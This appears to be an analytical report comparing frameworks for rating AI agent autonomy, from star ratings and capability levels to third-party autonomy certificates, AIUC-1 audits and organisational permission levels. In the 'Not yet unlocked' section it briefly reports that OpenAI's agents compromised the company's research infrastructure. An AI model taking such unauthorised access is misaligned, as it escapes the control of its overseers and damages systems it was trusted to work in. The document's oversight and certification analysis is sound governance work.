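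The definition in the table is easy to apply, but it gives the same rating to an agent that seeks approval and one that runs unattended. The definition in the introduction fits the argument better but is harder to apply, so the scale loses its main advantage. A developer who reports that an agent is "fully autonomous" on this scale should say which definition they used.

### The top step in 2026

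When the paper came out in February 2025, an agent that wrote and ran its own code could still seem like an extreme case, but by 2026 such agents were ordinary products. *From Assisted to Autonomous* (Hingel, 2026) names five commercial agents that plan changes to software, write and test the code, submit it and respond to reviewers' comments: GitHub Copilot, Devin, Claude Code, Sentry Seer and Datadog Bits Code. Hingel was writing for a company that sells coding tools, so the account may be too favorable to the products, but there is no dispute that they write and run code.

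All five agents need a person's approval before their code reaches production, the live version that customers use. Under the table's definition, this approval doesn't affect the level because the agent has already run its code to test it. All five therefore get four stars.

People also use the same coding agent in very different ways. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes engineers who keep autonomy low to limit risk and make mistakes easier to reverse, but who also run many agents in parallel to restructure large codebases. He asks what level each task deserves and what checks would justify it. The stars don't help answer that question, because the agent writes and runs code at every level.

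This crowding also occurs outside software engineering. The hypothetical research agent in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* runs code to analyse economic data whether its user is a consultant, an approver or an observer. It therefore stays at the same level on this scale, even though those roles are three different levels on the user-role scale.

Smolagents itself makes the crowding worse. Many agents request a tool by writing its name and arguments in JSON, a standard data format. The library's default agent type, CodeAgent, writes the request in Python instead. The documentation gives good reasons for using Python. It lets the model nest one action inside another, store an image for later use and define a function that it can call again, and models have seen plenty of code in training. But if a developer gives both types the same weather tool, the JSON agent gets three stars and the Python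 agent gets four. Under the table's definition, Hugging Face's default is the kind of agent that four of the company's researchers said nobody should develop.

The default looks less alarming in context. Hugging Face's *smolagents 1.25.0*, the library's package page from May 2026, distinguishes agents that write their actions in code from "agents being used to write code" and lists several sandboxes in which the code can run. A CodeAgent in a sandbox with one weather tool has far less than complete freedom. The four stars show that the model can combine its tools in ways the developer didn't write, but not how much those combinations can do.

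The scale still separates products at its lower levels. A company comparing customer-service systems could use it to distinguish one that sends messages down fixed branches from one that chooses its own sequence of tools. The second needs more testing, and a log of each step so that someone can trace an error. The scale is least useful for comparing agents that all write code but differ in who checks the code and what the code can access, and much of the current argument about autonomy concerns these agents.

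### How the stars moved

The levels in the smolagents documentation have changed since Mitchell and colleagues adapted them. The blog post *Agents, agents, better agents…* quotes the table from the library's launch. In that table, multi-step agents and multi-agent systems (where one agent's program can start another's) share the top rating. By November 2025, the documentation listed newly added code agents at the top and multi-step agents lower than before.

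| Type of program | Launch table | Five-step version in the 2025 paper | Documentation, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Router | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Tool call | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Multi-step agent | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Multi-agent system | 3 of 3 | Not rated | 3 of 3 |
| Agent that writes code | Not listed | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

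A multi-step agent's rating could therefore drop by one star even if its code didn't change. Hugging Face presents agency as a continuous spectrum, so its engineers may not mind exactly where the star levels fall. But the change would matter to a company whose 2024 purchasing rules banned three-star agents, because under the later table those rules would allow the multi-step agents they were meant to exclude.

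The revision usefully separates agents limited to the developer's functions from agents that can write their own. But it gives two stars both to a program that calls one tool and stops and to one that keeps calling tools until the model ends the run. Mitchell and colleagues' version rates the two differently, and their own analysis supports this, because once a program runs in a loop, a wrong result can affect the next step.

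## Rating what the system is able to do

Capability ratings record how well a system does its work, which the stars leave out. The best-known ones come from Google DeepMind. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out to grade progress towards AGI, which they describe as an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They have since revised the paper.

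"Levels of AGI" contains two scales, and only the levels of AGI measure capability. People often misread the two as a single scale on which AI becomes more autonomous as it becomes more capable.

### Two scales in one paper

The levels of AGI combine performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). An "emerging" system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people with the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults.

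Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on a few. In September 2023, ChatGPT was general but only at the emerging level, because it was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

The autonomy levels describe how a person and an AI system work together:

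| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1, tool | The human controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2, consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
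| 3, collaborator | Both coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
| 4, expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does subtasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5, agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistants | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

The last column connects the two scales. Morris and colleagues write that growing capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". Unlocking a level means that people could probably deploy AI in that role successfully. Designers and users still choose whether to do so, and may prefer a lower level for safety, education or enjoyment. In the paper's example, driving instructors and examiners would still want cars with no automation in a future where fully self-driving cars are common.

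Published descriptions have confused the two scales in opposite ways. Lassiter and Bent summarise the paper as suggesting that AI achieves higher autonomy as its capabilities progress, which leaves out people's choice of how much autonomy to deploy. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) reported that Google's levels ignore the possibility of autonomous AI, which is true of the levels of AGI, but the same paper also includes autonomy levels. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) separates the two correctly, but criticises the autonomy levels for describing what people choose to deploy and not a system's own capacity for self-direction.

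### Potential counts, deployment does not

One of the paper's six principles for defining AGI is to focus on potential, not deployment. A system qualifies once it has shown that it can do the required tasks to the required standard, even if nobody uses it for them. The paper's reason is that deployment depends on law, ethics and social acceptance as well as technology. If AGI were defined as having replaced a certain share of workers, a new employment law could change a system's level even though the system stayed the same.

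The level of AGI therefore describes the system, and it stays the same even if the system is never deployed or a hospital only allows it to draft letters. An autonomy level applies to a particular use. According to the paper, developers might deploy one AGI at different autonomy levels in different circumstances, so the same system could be a consultant in the hospital and an agent in a warehouse.

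Testing a system makes it harder to separate from its deployment. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert because it draws better than most people. They add that it may be only competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best pictures. They also want tests that approximate performance in real use. But the more realistic the test, the more the result depends on the interface, which is part of the product and not of the model. Anyone who rates "the system" therefore has to decide how much of the product to include. This matters even more for agents, since a model without tools can't do most of an agent's work.

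The levels of AGI also lack an agreed test, so a general system's level is still a matter of judgement, even though the percentiles are exact. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark and said only that the percentage of tasks a system must pass would be very high and probably below 100%. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), found that existing tests neither covered the full breadth of human cognition nor compared systems robustly with people. It proposed a taxonomy of the mental abilities that tests should cover, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build the tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, finds that the step from percentiles to levels needs further specification.

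### "Not yet unlocked"

Morris and colleagues give only one example of autonomy level 5, an autonomous personal assistant, which their table marks "not yet unlocked". The revised version keeps that entry, which no longer describes what agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

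Much of this work still fits level 4 better than level 5. The intern works under human direction, and people set the research priorities. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But elsewhere, people already let coding agents run for long stretches without approving their actions, which fits level 5 in all but one respect.

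Level 5 also has a condition that is not in the table. Morris and colleagues say that the level implicitly requires an agent to act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and to know when to consult people. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service in which it trained them. Those agents had considerable skill but did not meet the condition. So for many kinds of software work, the main obstacle to level 5 is now whether people can trust the agent, which a scale of performance and generality does not measure directly.

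The timing also differs from the table's forecast that level 5 would be likely only with exceptional AGI or superintelligence. However, the paper says that general systems will develop unevenly and that their strengths may unlock higher autonomy for particular tasks. Software seems to be such a case.

### Autonomy as a range of tasks

Other researchers make autonomy itself a matter of capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Their levels combine the range of tasks that a system can do with the part left to its "principal", the person or group it acts for:

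| Level | What the system can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Only what the principal dictates | Dictates every action |
| A.1, restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees all the others |
| A.2, partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control |
| A.3, intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4, high | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the system when those circumstances don't hold |
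| A.5, full | All tasks | Nothing |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, Waymo's self-driving car at A.4, and both AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3. AlphaGo can only play the board game Go, while Claude with tools can browse the web and write code. Their equal rating makes sense if "most tasks" means most of the tasks in a system's own domain. They rate breadth separately, as "generality", giving AlphaGo 1 out of 5 and Claude 3. But this reading of "most tasks" works much better for AlphaGo than for an assistant, because nobody has listed an assistant's tasks.

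The ratings also depend on how each system is set up and used, not only on its ability. AlphaGo stops short of A.4 because people had to start and end its games, deal with technical problems and make sure it followed tournament protocol. A programmer could have made it start its own games without improving its play. ChatGPT-3.5 is at A.2 partly because someone has to give it tasks and check its answers. The need to check reflects a real weakness of the model, but many people used it without checking anything.

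Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that a system's profile can change significantly with its tools, architecture or deployment. Separately from autonomy, they rate how much a system can affect its environment, which they call "efficacy". They rate an agent with intermediate impact E.2 in a simulation and E.4 in the physical world. Their autonomy scale does not adjust for the setting in this way, although they rated Claude "with tool use", which shows that the model alone was not enough to determine a level.

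### The hardest task an agent can finish

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy in a way that a tester can calculate. They argue that whether an agent automates work or merely assists with it depends on the size of the task. An agent might write a sorting program alone but only help someone prepare a lecture on algorithms. Its autonomy level is the highest task complexity at which it succeeds often enough:

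Autonomy = max { *k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H* }

Here *k* is a level of complexity, SR(*k*) is the share of tasks at that level that the agent completes without human help, and *H* is the success rate that someone requires. Suppose a tester gives an agent 50 tasks at each of five levels and gets these invented results:

| Complexity *k* | Tasks completed | SR(*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 of 50 | 96% |
| 2 | 46 of 50 | 92% |
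| 3 | 42 of 50 | 84% |
| 4 | 35 of 50 | 70% |
| 5 | 26 of 50 | 52% |

If the threshold *H* is 80%, the agent's level is 3. A hospital that needs 90% would put the same agent at level 2, and someone collecting rough ideas, who needs only 50%, would put it at level 5. A level on this scale therefore means little without its threshold.

Wang and colleagues' verbal definition also requires "statistical confidence", which the formula omits. With 42 successes in 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%, so the tester can't be confident that the true rate at level 3 is above 80%. At level 2 the interval starts at about 81%, so a cautious tester would report level 2 until they had run more tests.

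The formula also allows an agent to skip a level. If the agent had completed 41 of the 50 tasks at level 5 (82%), its level would jump to 5, even though it still failed 30% of the tasks at level 4. This could happen in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled to find information and to coordinate with others particularly on simpler tasks. It would be safer to define the level as the highest one where the agent meets the threshold both at that level and at every level below it.

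To measure complexity, Wang and colleagues group the clicks and other small actions in an agent's log into a hierarchy of meaningful steps. A task's complexity is the number of smallest steps under it. If "edit layout and theme" consists of switching the colours and adjusting the title fonts, it has a complexity of 2. They prefer this to the time a person would need, because people differ in ability. As a check, they had a language model compare tasks from neighbouring levels, and it judged the task from the higher level more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. This reasonably supports the ordering, but because the count comes from what an agent did, two agents that take different routes through the same task could give it different complexities.

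Their results show that a level on this scale belongs to an agent doing a particular kind of work, not to a model alone. On the few coding benchmarks that allow a fair comparison, agents did better with the OpenHands scaffold than with the SWE-agent scaffold, and better with Claude models than with GPT models, especially on tasks of medium complexity. Agents also showed more autonomy in design than in most other areas, while in software engineering their success fell sharply as tasks became more complex.

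The available tests also limit an agent's level, because it can't score higher than the hardest task it is given. Outside computing, business and office work, most of the tasks had a complexity of 6 or less. Only 0.3% of the benchmark examples involved legal work, so a low level in law may reflect the tests more than the agent's ability. Newer agents would also do better than those whose logs Wang and colleagues collected.

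The practical advice is to split up tasks that are too complex. If an agent's success rate at implementing a whole reinforcement-learning algorithm is below the user's threshold, the user can have it write one part at a time. The agent can do these smaller parts reliably without being any more capable, but someone has to divide the work and put the results together.

Wang and colleagues' formula uses one success rate at a time. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter scale, on which a system must meet a threshold in each family of abilities, such as memory, tool use and social interaction. A system's score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. An agent that programs very well but forgets its instructions would therefore stay at a low level, though it could reach a high level for programming on Wang and colleagues' scale.

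### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI once treated autonomy as a single stage of capability. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported on an internal classification with five levels, which Axios lists as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Level 3 meant systems that could act on a user's behalf for several days, according to the Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. The company's leaders told staff that its systems were at level 1 and close to level 2.

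The order of the levels was doubtful from the beginning. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that plenty of people act as agents without being able to solve the doctorate-level problems expected at level 2. There was no obvious reason why AI should have to solve them first.

The stages are now mainly of historical interest. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). The company's June 2026 plan, which Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out in *Built for broad benefit*, has three goals: that researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone. It doesn't mention the five stages. The research intern was a milestone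 towards the automated researcher, and OpenAI defined it by the work it could do.

### What a capability rating makes possible

Developers can measure capability before anyone uses the product, because a capability test needs only the system and some tasks. Rating the user's role requires at least a product design, and rating a deployment requires the system to be in use. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, a category in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It restricted the model to more secure research environments, and in the following week the computing power allocated to training work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The company could act on this evidence without knowing who would use the model or how closely they would supervise it.

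Capability ratings also help buyers compare agents. Two agents whose users act as approvers have the same level on the user-role scale, even if one finishes twice as many jobs. A buyer can give both the same tasks to find out which is better and on which kinds of work. The comparison is fair only if both agents have suitable tools and similar resources, which the buyer can arrange.

Finally, people can plan for capabilities that don't exist yet. Morris and colleagues' table lists the capabilities likely to unlock each autonomy level and risks that level may bring, such as over-trust at level 2 and mass job losses at level 4. A government could use the table to prepare before the products arrive. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, November 2026) reported that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on such limits, with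 safeguards required before each step up. A rule of this kind has to refer to capability, because once a system is deployed it is too late to put the safeguards in place first.

### One level for every setting

The drawback of testing a system apart from its use is that one rating covers every use. As with the star ratings, a coding agent gets the same level at a bank whose engineers approve each command as at a games studio that lets it work all night.

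This isn't a defect in the levels of AGI, since they don't claim to measure autonomy and Morris and colleagues have a separate scale for the human's role. Some frameworks for organisations also separate what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. The problem arises when a capability rating is the only rating and is called "autonomy". Someone who reads that the bank's agent has high autonomy will reasonably think it acts alone, which would be wrong on the view that autonomy is a design decision.

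The rating fits the studio better than the bank because Wang and colleagues count what an agent completes without help. The level is a fair guide to which jobs the studio's agent can finish by morning. But a bank engineer who corrects a mistake halfway through may get the agent to complete a job well above its level, as OpenAI's researchers often do on longer tasks. The bank can still use the level to estimate how often its engineers will have to step in, but not to predict whether they will notice when they should.

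## Certifying one configuration of an agent

Autonomy certificates would let the bank's coding agent and the games studio's have different levels, even though they are the same product. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose the certificates as an application of their five user roles, not as a new scale. A third party would issue a digital document stating the highest of the five levels at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply only to one technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) in one operational environment.

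The bank's agent, which waits for an engineer to approve each command, could have a certificate for L4, where the user is an approver. The studio's agent, which works all night without asking anyone, would need one for L5. The paper's examples of what a specification includes don't mention approval settings. A usable certificate would have to list those settings, since they put these two agents at different levels.

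### How a developer would get a certificate

The developer would choose a level and prepare an autonomy case, evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. They would give the certifier this case and a working agent, deployed privately for testing. The certifier would run its own private tests. If the results supported the case, it would issue a certificate for that level. Otherwise it would explain the problem and ask for a revised agent, a revised case or both.

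The authors suggest that a certifier could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a company, or a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models. The certificate would be part of the agent's metadata, where other developers and their agents could read it.

If the agent or its environment changed, the developer would have to repeat the procedure to renew the certificate. The certifier could move faster if the change was minor and it had approved the previous case.

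### Autonomy cases and safety cases

The authors model the autonomy case on the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given context. Both kinds of case consist of objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. An L4 case for the bank's agent might look like this:

- **Objective:** The agent never runs a command without an engineer's approval.
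- **Argument:** The scaffold holds every command until approval arrives, and the model cannot change the scaffold.
- **Evidence:** The certifier can read the scaffold's code and the logs of several hundred test jobs.
- **Scope:** The case covers one version of the model, with a fixed list of tools, on the bank's test servers.

This case is fairly easy to make because ordinary code enforces the approvals. An L3 case would be harder, since an L3 agent has to consult its user at the right moments and the model usually decides when those are. Suppose that in 500 test jobs the agent consulted its user every time it should have. By a standard statistical rule, the developer could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 3/500, or 0.6%. A company that ran 10,000 jobs a year might still have up to 60 in which the agent went ahead without asking, or more if its jobs were harder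 than the tests.

A developer could use an autonomy case as part of a safety case. For example, they could argue that an L3 agent is safe for high-stakes work because it will ask for advice before acting. They would also need evidence that the users' advice is good enough to prevent harm, which the autonomy case doesn't provide. An L5 agent, though fully autonomous, could have a strong safety case if it runs in a sealed simulation.

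### Why certify a configuration

The main advantage of a certificate is that it specifies which configuration of an agent has the level. Two people who disagree about whether a coding agent is "level 4" may have different models or approval settings in mind. With a certificate, they could check which model and settings it covers, and another tester could repeat the tests on the same configuration.

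An independent certifier also has less reason than the vendor to describe the agent favorably. A vendor may want its agent to sound highly autonomous to customers but closely supervised to regulators. The certifier would have access to the agent and could test how it behaves.

Other developers could use the result too, since anyone combining agents from several companies needs to know which ones will stop and ask questions. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a machine-readable format that extends a standard type of digital certificate to include an agent's trust level, its capabilities, limits on delegation and a way to check whether the certificate has been revoked. The draft is about identifying agents, but the same kind of certificate could also include an autonomy level.

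Finally, certificates could help testers design better safety tests. Feng, McDonald and Zhang consider a test of whether an agent can earn money by itself, an ability some AI companies treat as a warning sign. An L5 agent might pass while an L4 agent fails only because nobody is there to approve a step. If one click would let the L4 agent succeed, the two pose similar risks. A tester who knew the agent's level would know to provide that approval during the test.

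### When the agent changes every few weeks

Renewal is the hardest part of the proposal to put into practice. Suppose a developer changes the model or tools every three weeks. If each renewal takes one week and the developer releases changes immediately, the agent has no valid certificate for a third of the time. If renewal takes three weeks or more, the agent is never certified, because the developer has replaced each configuration by the time its certificate arrives. The developer could hold back every change until it was certified, but that would also delay security fixes.

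Existing audits are slower than this. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the auditing firm Schellman, estimates that most organisations need four to eight weeks to be assessed under AIUC-1, a commercial standard for AI agents. This estimate includes time for fixing problems, so a renewal should be quicker, but it would have to be several times quicker to keep up with the developer in the example.

It is also unclear what should happen to an agent's unfinished work when its certificate lapses. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents, acknowledges that its certification scheme has no formal protocol for this. It recommends defining six states, from "uncertified" to "revoked", with rules for moving between them and for what an agent may do while under review.

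Reassessing only what a change affects can save time. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs AIUC-1, recommends this for banks wherever they can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. It made the recommendation in *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Targeted reassessment would work well for a new limit on payments but less well for a new model, which may change when the agent asks for help, how it plans and which tools it uses.

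The effect of changing the model also depends on the level. If the scaffold enforces every approval and the new model can't get around it, the bank's L4 case changes little. But an L3 case that relies on the model's judgement about when to consult the user would need a new round of tests. This gives developers who want to change models often a practical reason to enforce the user's role in code.

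AIUC would also have banks reassess an agent after a serious incident, a change in outside threats or the discovery of a new capability. None of these requires a change in the configuration, so they would not by themselves trigger the renewal rule for autonomy certificates.

Another option is to replace renewal with continuous testing. *Soei* (2026) proposes granting a coding agent an autonomy level for each class of task when its test results are good enough. The agent automatically loses the level if later tests or production data cross a threshold, for instance after a model upgrade. Continuous testing could keep up with frequent changes, but an outside certifier could hardly examine each one. The certifier would probably have to vouch for the testing process instead, which gives weaker assurance about any particular configuration.

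### When the customer chooses the settings

The proposed procedure assumes that one developer knows the whole configuration, but customers often choose an agent's tools, instructions and approval settings. A product with ten optional tools and three approval settings has 2¹⁰ × 3 = 3,072 configurations before the customer writes any instructions, so the vendor can't submit each one separately.

The vendor could certify the default configuration, but the certificate might become invalid as soon as a customer changed a setting. The vendor could also certify the highest level that any setting allows. For a coding agent with a switch that turns off all approvals, that would be L5, which wouldn't help a bank that leaves approvals on. Testing the version with every tool included wouldn't be enough either. Removing a tool usually limits what an agent can do, but removing the one it uses to message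 its user would make it more autonomous.

Alternatively, the customer could apply for the certificate. This fits the proposal best, because only the party that makes the final choices knows the full specification. But a bank that bought an agent would struggle to write an autonomy case for a model it didn't build. It would need evidence from the vendor about the model and scaffold, and could add its own evidence about permissions and approvals.

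AIUC recommends a similar division of work. A bank can use a provider's certificate in its own checks, but the certificate doesn't show that the bank has configured the agent properly. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) goes further and bases the allowed level of autonomy on how much accountability the deploying organisation is willing to accept.

### The maximum level and the actual level

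The level on an autonomy certificate is the agent's maximum and doesn't describe how people use the agent. A programmer might use an agent certified for L4 only to complete lines of code. Another might approve every request without reading it, which makes them an observer in practice. The certificate would still be valid in both cases because the agent would not have exceeded its maximum level.

This limits one proposed use of the certificates, choosing agents that will work well together. A team of agents certified for up to L5 would still stall if they were all set to L1. Someone assembling the team needs to know the level at which each agent actually operates. The autonomy case has to show how the agent behaves, so it should contain that level, and the certifier could easily add it to the certificate.

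A single maximum level also doesn't show how autonomy differs between tasks. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that certification should be task-specific, so that permission to compare products doesn't include permission to pay for them. An L4 certificate would fit a shopping agent that compares products on its own but asks before every payment, but the level wouldn't show which of those actions needs approval.

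*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more detailed ceiling, an operational envelope. It combines an autonomy level with a list of permitted actions, the subject areas the agent may work in, conditions that must always hold and the relevant regulations. An agent complies only if every step of its work meets all of these requirements. Higher autonomy levels also require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. Such an envelope could set different rules for comparing and paying, but it would take longer to write and be harder to read than a single number.

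### Existing certificates for agents

As of December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had issued an autonomy certificate. The closest thing is a sample on the website of Accenture, a consulting company that runs a gallery of AI agents. Accenture's *Agent Maturity* cites "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" as an inspiration and shows an "in-development" certificate that places an investment-research agent at "L3 — User as Consultant". The certificate's issue date is January 2025, before the paper came out, so the date is probably a placeholder.

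Accenture uses the level to rate an agent's maturity, not to set a limit. A language model assigns the level by answering yes-or-no questions about the agent's metadata. The questions for L3 are mostly about whether several agents coordinate. The sample agent qualifies because its component agents coordinate, but none of the answers mentions the agent consulting its user. The certificate also refers to "supervised approvals", which would suggest L4 on the original scale.

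Like the proposal, the scheme records what was assessed. According to Accenture's *Certifying Agents*, the evidence for each certificate includes an unchangeable snapshot of the agent's code. However, Accenture runs both the gallery and the assessments, so it isn't the independent third party the proposal calls for.

Companies already use AIUC-1, but it has no autonomy levels. AIUC applies it to "identified agentic systems", which in practice can be entire products. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine's financial operations platform received the certificate in November 2026. An accredited auditor assesses the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

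Some AIUC-1 requirements apply to the company, such as having an acceptable-use policy and a plan for security breaches, while others apply to the product, such as letting outside experts test whether the agent makes unauthorised tool calls. Sensiba, another auditing firm, adds that auditors must review the production code, configuration and logs. AIUC-1 therefore certifies a product, based partly on how the company operates. ISO 42001, an international standard, applies more clearly to the company because it covers an organisation's overall system for managing AI.

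AIUC-1 lists human approval for sensitive actions as only a supplemental control, so a certified agent may never ask its user for approval. Buyers can also mistake the certificate's scope. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* notes that certified companies get a badge for their website's footer. A visitor who sees it there could easily assume that the certificate covers everything the company sells.

Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools and data to include. He advises buyers to check that the audit covered the model versions and tools they will use. He also worries about conflicts of interest, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. AIUC's founders respond that their company would lose money if certified agents caused insured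 losses. This gives AIUC an incentive to test carefully, at least for harms that the insurance covers. A company that issued autonomy certificates without selling insurance would also want to please its customers, but it would lack this incentive to be strict.

AIUC-1 largely avoids the renewal problem by scheduling technical tests at least every three months and a reassessment every year. An agent that changed every three weeks would go through about four configurations between tests. Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors, warns that a year-old pass reveals very little about the current system. Other schemes have longer intervals. AI CERTs reports that UL, a product-testing company, issues AI certificates for three years, with annual visits and possible suspension if the product changes. A fixed schedule makes certification affordable, but the certificate then covers configurations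 that no outsider has tested. AIUC-1 relies on the vendor to test and approve those changes itself.

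## Rating the deployment an organisation authorises

An organisation that deploys an agent has to decide how much the agent may do alone, no matter how capable or certified it is. Some scales classify the deployment that results from this decision, so the level depends on the organisation's purpose, data, staff and tolerance for risk as well as on the software.

*Separating Capability from Permission*, a July 2026 paper by ExxonMobil staff, gives every system two ratings. The capability level (C1 to C5) describes what the system can do, and the allowed autonomy level (A1 to A5) describes what the company permits it to do in a particular deployment. The paper compares this to how companies treat employees, who may be able to do something but still need a manager's approval first.

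| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what the company permits | What people do at this A level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called, like a pattern-recognition model | Single, bounded tasks that a person starts | Carry out the work ("hands on") |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions, such as forecasts | Advice, but no action | Give instructions and decide ("instructions on") |
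| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person defines | Workflows of several steps, with approval, a way to reverse them or other safeguards | Supervise ("eyes on") |
| 4 | Plan and complete an open-ended workflow from a goal | Open-ended work within fixed limits, without approval of each step | Set goals and constraints ("mind on") |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | Operational decisions within authorised policies | Set policies ("mind off") |

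The order of A1 and A2 makes more sense as a ranking by scope than by freedom to act. An A1 agent carries out small tasks, and a mistake stays within one request. An A2 agent only advises, but bad advice can affect a larger decision.

### From capability to permission

The company reaches an allowed level in five steps:

1. Reviewers rate the system's capability. If several agents work together, they rate the combination, which may be able to do more than any of its members.
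2. The capability level sets an upper bound. A C4 system can get A4 at most.
3. Reviewers consider how the system would operate in this deployment. They look at how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist.
4. They decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider a lower level.
5. The process ends at A1. If the risk is too high even there, the company doesn't deploy the system in its current form and redesigns it.

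The fourth step largely determines which level is authorised, but the framework sets no threshold for it. ExxonMobil uses its existing risk questionnaires and decision process, and the framework lets other organisations use their own. Two companies could therefore follow the same steps with the same agent and authorise different levels. This is deliberate, because the authorised level is meant to reflect how much accountability each organisation will accept.

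### Two systems at ExxonMobil

The paper applies the procedure to two of ExxonMobil's own systems. One repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When someone asks it to find and fix gaps, a supervising agent directs one specialist agent to locate them, another to read the logs for the cause, and a third to start a repair job. Each specialist is C3, but together they plan and complete several steps towards a goal, so the system is C4.

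The system could run at A4, but ExxonMobil runs it at A3 because an ungoverned repair job could corrupt downstream data or introduce errors that nobody notices. At A3, a person monitors the results and approves consequential repairs. The company is comfortable with this level because staff can check the results independently and reverse the repairs. According to the paper, A2 would also be viable, with the system recommending repairs and people carrying them out. The company could move between A2 and A3 as its confidence changed, without rating the system's capability again.

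The other system advises engineers on oil and gas wells, who have about 20,000 unstructured field reports to review each year. It answers questions about these reports, engineering drawings and sensor data, and can calculate what size of equipment a well needs. Its supervising agent sends each question to a suitable specialist but doesn't work out a plan for an open-ended goal, so the system is C3 and not C4.

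ExxonMobil runs this system at A2, one level below its upper bound. Engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and interpreting them often takes knowledge that engineers have never written down. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in the well. At A2, an engineer still has a chance to catch a bad recommendation.

The reasons are specific enough for an outsider to dispute, which is an advantage over a bare number. But the paper reports no error rates at the chosen levels or any others, so there is no evidence that A3 and A2 were the right choices. The data-repair case also shows that the procedure can leave more than one acceptable answer. One of the framework's design principles is that different reviewers should reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, but ExxonMobil's staff leave testing this to future work.

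### Tiers for financial firms

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way for banks and other financial firms to describe their agents. Hsu formerly headed the agency that regulates national banks in the United States, and the project comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The paper is a working draft that began to circulate in autumn 2026.

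The scale explicitly classifies deployments. A deployment's identity includes the model version, scaffold, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner, and the time at which all of these were in force. An agent with read-only access in a sandbox and the same agent with access to live systems are therefore two deployments. A vendor's rating can be useful evidence about either one, but it isn't enough to classify them, because the tier also describes the bank's own settings.

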